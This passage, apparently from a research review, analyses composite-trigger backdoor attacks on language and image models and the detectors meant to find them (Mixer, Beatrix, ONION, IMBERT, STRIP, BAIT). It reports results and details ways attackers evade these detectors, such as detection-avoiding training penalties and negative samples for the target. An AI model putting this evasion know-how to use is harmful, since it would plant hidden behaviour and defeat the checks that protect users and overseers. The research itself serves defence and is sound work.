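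All these experiments split the prompt into two parts. In one variation, the researchers put two keys in one or both parts, for three or four keys in total, and the attack still succeeded nearly every time. However, they report no false triggered rates for it, so we can't tell whether the model needed all the keys. For three parts, they propose treating two as a unit and applying the method in stages, but they did not try this. They acknowledge that preventing every false activation becomes difficult with many parts, as the jump from 7 to 62 wrong arrangements illustrates.

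### Do later studies test the whole condition?

The best-known later version of the attack is CTBA, in the benchmark *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024). *BackdoorLLM* cites the attack by Huang and colleagues as the source of CTBA, but inserts the three keys, "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", at separate places in the same instruction instead of spreading them over different parts of the prompt. In one task, the target is a refusal to follow a harmless instruction. Four backdoored models refused 82 to 90 percent of the time with all three keys and at most 0.5 percent of the time with none.

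Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a test with only one or two of the three keys. The training data doesn't include negative samples either. For the task of making a model answer harmful questions, it consisted of 400 questions with all three keys and 400 with none. LLaMA-7B learned to respond to "frankly" alone under similar conditions. Each of the three keys is also the entire trigger of another backdoor in the benchmark. When Llama-2-7B was trained on "BadMagic" alone, that key produced the refusal 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.2 percent for the three keys together. The benchmark's composite backdoors may well respond to a single key, so a defence that works on them won't necessarily work against a trigger that requires the full combination.

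*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that models trained on a whole trigger respond to part of it. The paper tests pieces of the same three triggers on models backdoored with one trigger each. A Llama-2 model trained on "Discussing OpenAI" answered 32 of 50 harmful questions when the prompt contained only "OpenAI", practically the same number as with the full phrase. Another, trained on "BadMagic", answered 35 questions with the full word, 33 with "BadMag" and 16 with "gic".

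The low end of that range, 16 out of 50, could just be the background rate. In BackdoorLLM, Llama-2 models with these backdoors answered 32 to 38 percent of harmful questions with no trigger. The longer fragments clearly exceed that rate.

Li, Han and colleagues also searched automatically for substitute triggers and found strings, mostly gibberish, that worked about as well as the originals. On Llama-2, the substitutes had an average success rate of 80.3 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the originals. The search resembles an existing method for finding strings that get backdoor-free models to answer harmful questions, so some of the substitutes may exploit a general weakness instead of the backdoor.

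None of the attacks in that study is composite. But if the keys of a composite trigger are matched just as loosely, variants of each key could also work, and an attacker would have more than seven wrong arrangements to worry about. Huang and colleagues tested only the exact words.

A model may favour one condition even when the training data includes every incomplete combination. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that was supposed to activate only when a prompt began with a certain token and was longer than a set length. Although they included negative samples for each condition alone, the model began to respond to the token in prompts that were too short. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the token being either present or absent while length varies gradually. They got the intended behaviour by adding more negative samples with lengths close to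 the limit. Covering all 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations may therefore not be enough when one condition is a matter of degree.

Other researchers have spread triggers over a conversation. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (2024) points out that because a chat model rereads earlier messages before each reply, an attacker can divide a trigger among several user messages, each of which looks more natural than one message containing the whole trigger. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) put one token in each of two messages and trained models to refuse a harmless request once both had appeared. They also included negative samples with only one of the tokens. When they poisoned 5 percent of the conversations, the attack succeeded more than 99 percent of the time for rare tokens, and they report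 that it works only when both tokens are present.

That attack works regardless of which messages contain the tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues took steps to make position matter. Tong and colleagues also assume a weaker attacker, who supplies training conversations but does not run the training. Still, five percent of a fine-tuning set is a lot to contribute unnoticed, and the attacker must add the negative samples as well.

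Part of a trigger can lie outside the text. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026) describes a backdoor that activates at a chosen turn of the conversation, whatever the user has written. An attacker can combine this with a condition on the content of the current message, so that the same message gets a normal answer at one turn and the attacker's target output at another.

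## Which detectors find composite backdoors

Neural Cleanse and ABS missed the 2020 backdoors because each assumes something about triggers that isn't true of two whole objects in one picture. Other detectors also make assumptions, and Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that they have to, because without some knowledge of how the data should look, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature that predicts a label.

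In one experiment, researchers pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. The altered images were still correctly labelled, so a defender looking through the data would find nothing wrong. The researchers' other example requires no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", which by most definitions would count as a backdoor.

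The detectors that find composite backdoors mostly ignore the trigger's size and shape and examine the model's response. Two people standing side by side make a natural picture, and when ABS searched for patterns large enough to expose composite backdoors, it flagged every clean model as well. The model's response is abnormal because it labels a picture of persons A and B as a third person, C.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no function of the input. If g(k) is a model's average performance on examples with the feature after training on exactly k such examples, the feature's strength is

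$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

so a feature is strong if one more example of it changes the model a lot. "Contains both A and B" is a yes-or-no function like any other, so a composite trigger fits the definition. But the method looks for suspicious training examples, and in both composite attacks the attacker keeps the training data and hands over only the finished model.

### Mixing classes to look for a third

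Lin and colleagues suggested defending against their own attack by using the mixer on the finished model. The defender repeatedly mixes two random test images and records the model's prediction, then counts the predictions for mixtures containing each class. Their backdoored CIFAR-10 model classified mixtures containing an airplane most often as "airplane" and next most often as "bird". Mixtures containing an automobile also produced "bird" predictions. The defender infers the rule that an airplane and an automobile together produce the label "bird", and scores it by how far these frequencies stand out.

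A threshold on this score separated four clean CIFAR-10 models from six backdoored ones. With a full validation set, the method also detected all the backdoored variants from the training experiments, including one whose attack worked only 22.5 percent of the time. Another was the model that had learned to respond to the seam between two half-images. Every mixed image has a seam, so this model should be easy to detect, and a high score therefore doesn't establish that a backdoor is composite.

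The defence assumes that the defender knows how the attacker mixed the images. When Lin and colleagues tested a model with a different way of cutting and joining the halves, the score was low. This also raises some doubt about whether the trigger is simply the presence of an airplane and an automobile. If it were, another way of joining them would probably work too, unless the new cut destroyed the important features. At this tiny image size, the backdoor may depend partly on the layout of the mixture.

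Running time is the other difficulty. The defence would have taken more than 11 hours on the face model, which made it impractical. CIFAR-10 has only 45 pairs of classes, while the face model's 1,283 people make 822,403 pairs. Sampling pairs at random doesn't solve the problem, because person A would be paired with person B only about once in 1,283 draws, so the target would rarely appear in A's counts. The method also handles only pairs, and for a trigger of three faces there would be about 351 million combinations to consider.

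### Checking whether the activations fit the answer

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, start from a different assumption: an image that a backdoor has pushed into the class "bird" still doesn't look like a bird inside the network. Their detector, Beatrix, takes the activations at one layer as a matrix v, with a row for each channel (roughly, each kind of feature the layer detects) and a column for each position in the image. It then computes

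$$G = v\,v^{T}, \qquad G^{p} = \big(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^{T}\big)^{1/p}$$

The entry in row i and column j of G is large when channels i and j are both strongly active in the same places. Higher values of p give more weight to the strongest activations. Beatrix uses a small set of clean images to set a normal range for every entry in each class, extending ten median absolute deviations on either side of the median. It then measures how far a new image falls outside the ranges for the model's predicted class.

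A composite trigger doesn't obviously break this assumption, and may even suit it. The attack reuses the features of airplanes and automobiles, so a mixed image should activate those features even though the model labels it "bird". The original training includes a term that pulls together the internal representations of images with the same label, which might have hidden the difference. But when Ma and colleagues used the published attack code with the same trigger and target, Beatrix still caught 92.11 percent of triggered images, with false alarms on 5 percent of clean ones. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad item above a randomly chosen good one, was 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

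Beatrix, however, checks images as they arrive, and it can identify "bird" as the target class only after some triggered images have gone through the model. It therefore can't rule out a backdoor before anyone uses the model, as a backdoor scanner is meant to. It also needs access to the network's activations and some clean images of each class, usually 30 in these experiments. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a 5 percent false alarm rate means about 500 false alarms for every triggered input.

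An attacker who controls the training can also train the backdoor to evade Beatrix. Ma and colleagues tried this with a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image. They added a penalty that made triggered images resemble the target class in the quantities Beatrix measures. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty reduced detection to 83.3 percent at the same false alarm rate, and accuracy on clean images was 89.8 percent. A stronger penalty reduced detection to 40.5 percent, but accuracy fell to 69.5 percent, which a user would notice. They didn't repeat this with the composite trigger.

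### Filters that read the prompt

Huang and colleagues tested three defences that examine inputs to a language model. ONION deletes words one at a time and measures the change in perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. The method is based on the assumption that a trigger word is out of place, so deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply. ONION removed none of the instruction keys and 12.10 percent of the input keys.

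This failure is probably due more to the choice of words than to the composite design. ONION works best against rare words, and the keys were ordinary ones like "instantly". Huang and colleagues report no ONION result for a backdoor with a single common word, so the two can't be compared. In one respect, a composite trigger should be easier to disable, since removing any one key makes it incomplete. If a filter removed each of two keys independently 12 percent of the time, it would disable the trigger in about 23 percent of triggered prompts.

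IMBERT uses the model's own attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model puts on each word, to find suspicious words, and then deletes or masks them. The attack on the emotion messages still succeeded more than 95 percent of the time after this treatment. Huang and colleagues suspect that the link between input words and the next output word is less clear in a generative model than in the text classifiers IMBERT was designed for.

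The third defence, STRIP, comes from image classification and relies on a trigger dominating the rest of a picture. The defender blends the picture with many clean ones, and if the model's answer hardly changes, a trigger is probably responsible. Huang and colleagues tried it only on the backdoor split between a picture and a question, using 100 clean and 100 triggered examples. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it caught fewer than 30 percent of the triggered ones. They attribute the low rate to the question, which also determines the answer. A model asked about the weather may keep the same answer when the blended pictures show no weather at all, so clean inputs look stable too.

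They also argue that scattering the keys makes the trigger harder to notice. To test this, they measured how much the perplexity of the text changed when they scattered the two keys and when they placed them together. A smaller change is better for the attacker.

| Text inspected | One key in each part | Both in the instruction | Both in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets: instruction only | 373.69 | 783.21 | 0 |
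| Tweets: input only | 54.15 | 0 | 115.29 |
| Tweets: whole prompt | 26.99 | 24.97 | 24.05 |
| Emotion messages: whole prompt | 26.96 | 30.52 | 22.29 |
| General instructions: whole prompt | 19.55 | 31.72 | 10.29 |

Splitting the keys between parts of the tweet prompts roughly halves the change in perplexity within a single part. Over the whole prompt, however, scattering the keys changes perplexity more than putting both in the input does, on all three datasets. Huang and colleagues answer that the attacker usually doesn't know how a defender will inspect the prompt, and conclude that their attack is generally stealthier whatever the inspection method. The figures support a narrower claim, that scattering helps against a filter that checks each part separately. A defender can avoid the problem by checking the parts together.

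### Searching for the target text

Trigger inversion is much harder on a language model than on a classifier, because a classifier has a fixed list of labels to try as targets, while a language model's target could be any text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) tested four methods that search for the trigger and target at the same time on a backdoored Llama-2 model. All four got stuck at a loss of around 4.5, while the true trigger and target gave 0.1.

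The BAIT scanner ignores the trigger and searches only for the target, the output the attacker wants. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When an attacker trains a model to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, the model also learns to continue that sentence from its earlier words. If the sentence is unusual, almost all the training samples that contain its opening are poisoned. Someone who supplies the first token after a harmless prompt may therefore get the rest without knowing the trigger.

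The negative samples in a composite attack don't prevent this. They train the model not to start the target when keys are missing, but they include no examples of what to do once the target has begun, so the keys protect only the first step, no matter how many the trigger has.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for the effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability of the correct t-th target token when the model has an arbitrary prompt and the first t − 1 target tokens. Then

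$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}, \qquad t = 2,\dots,m$$

Here ε is the share of training samples that are poisoned, m is the target's length in tokens, and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the model assigns to the whole target on poisoned samples, and β is the corresponding figure for normal answers on clean samples. The second term in the denominator accounts for clean answers that happen to match the target.

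Their worked example is a Llama-3 model with Huang's type of composite backdoor, where α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The vocabulary has 128,257 tokens, so the second term is only about 0.0000013, while the first is between 0.008 and 0.01. Leaving out the second term makes ε cancel:

$$Q(t)\;\gtrsim\;\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

This gives 0.8^0.3 ≈ 0.94 for the second token and 0.8^1.1 ≈ 0.78 for the tenth. So every target token after the first should be more likely than all the alternatives combined, even though only 1 percent of the samples were poisoned.

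The derivation assumes that the target never occurs in the clean data and that the model learns each of its tokens about equally well. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models with composite backdoors and found it roughly right. The derivation is usually least reliable at the start of the target, because many ordinary answers begin with the same word. One of their targets was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the true average probability of "have" was 0.68, but estimates from 20 prompts ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

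BAIT deals with this as follows:

1. It takes 20 clean prompts and appends the same candidate first token to the answer of each. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts. If the average strongly favours one token, BAIT takes it. If the probabilities are spread widely, it gives up on that candidate.
3. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and chooses the one that leads to the most confident prediction a step later.
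4. It continues until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If the best average over all candidates exceeds 0.9, it reports a backdoor and prints the text it found.

In the kidnapping example, one set of prompts gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely word after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so looking one step ahead was enough to recover the target.

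### How well BAIT does on composite backdoors

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. Its average ROC-AUC on 122 of them was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods they had adapted to language models. The composite experiments used 110 of these models, half of them backdoored and half clean. The table shows the results for those 110, with the best of the five rival methods in each row.

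| Model | Training data | BAIT, ROC-AUC | Best rival, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3 8B | Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 7B | Alpaca | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2 7B | Self-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3 8B | Self-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | Self-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.70 |

At the 0.9 threshold, BAIT found 54 of the 55 backdoored models and raised one false alarm among 55 clean ones. It also correctly classified 20 larger models, 12 of which had composite backdoors. Scans took about 4 to 40 minutes on average for the smaller models and up to 95 minutes for the larger ones, and models with larger vocabularies took longer. BAIT needs only a model's output probabilities, so it can scan models whose weights are secret. It flagged three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had backdoored with two-phrase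 triggers through the company's fine-tuning service.

The composite triggers in these tests were pairs of short sentences, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message, instead of the single words that Huang and colleagues used. The main results don't include false triggered rates, so some of the models may have responded to one sentence alone. Neither point matters much for BAIT, because it never searches for the trigger. For the same reason, BAIT's success is not evidence about whether a backdoor is composite.

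BAIT looks for a fixed target text, such as the sentence with the malicious link that Huang and colleagues made models add to their answers. It has no obvious way to find the backdoor in their emotion experiments, because the target "joy" is a normal answer and leaves little or nothing for the model to continue. It also has no obvious way to find a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful questions, because the answers have no wording in common.

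Rewording the target hid the backdoor from BAIT only when the attack was unreliable, in tests by Shen and colleagues. They trained models with a two-part trigger and 10 or 20 paraphrases of "Micheal! He is the best!" as targets. When 10 percent of samples were poisoned, BAIT missed both models, with scores of 0.835 and 0.528, but the attack worked only about half the time. When 20 percent were poisoned, the attack worked more than 90 percent of the time and BAIT detected both models.

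A more direct countermeasure extends the idea of negative samples from the trigger to the target. The attacker scatters pieces of the target through normal answers to prompts without the trigger, so that the model learns not to complete it. Shen and colleagues added as many of these samples as poisoned ones:

| Poisoned samples (and as many negative ones) | Attack success rate | Target without trigger | Quality of normal answers | BAIT score |
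|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 11.21 | 0.346 |
| 10% | 83% | 7% | 8.84 | 0.933 |
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 7.56 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 100% | 10% | 6.43 | 0.756 |

The quality column measures word overlap with reference answers, and low values are normal for these data. BAIT misses the last two models, but the quality of their normal answers has dropped by about 33 and 43 percent, and they produce the target for about one in ten prompts that contain no trigger. An attacker who used a composite trigger to avoid accidental activation would have lost most of the benefit. The missed models also score far above the clean one, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though probably with more false alarms.
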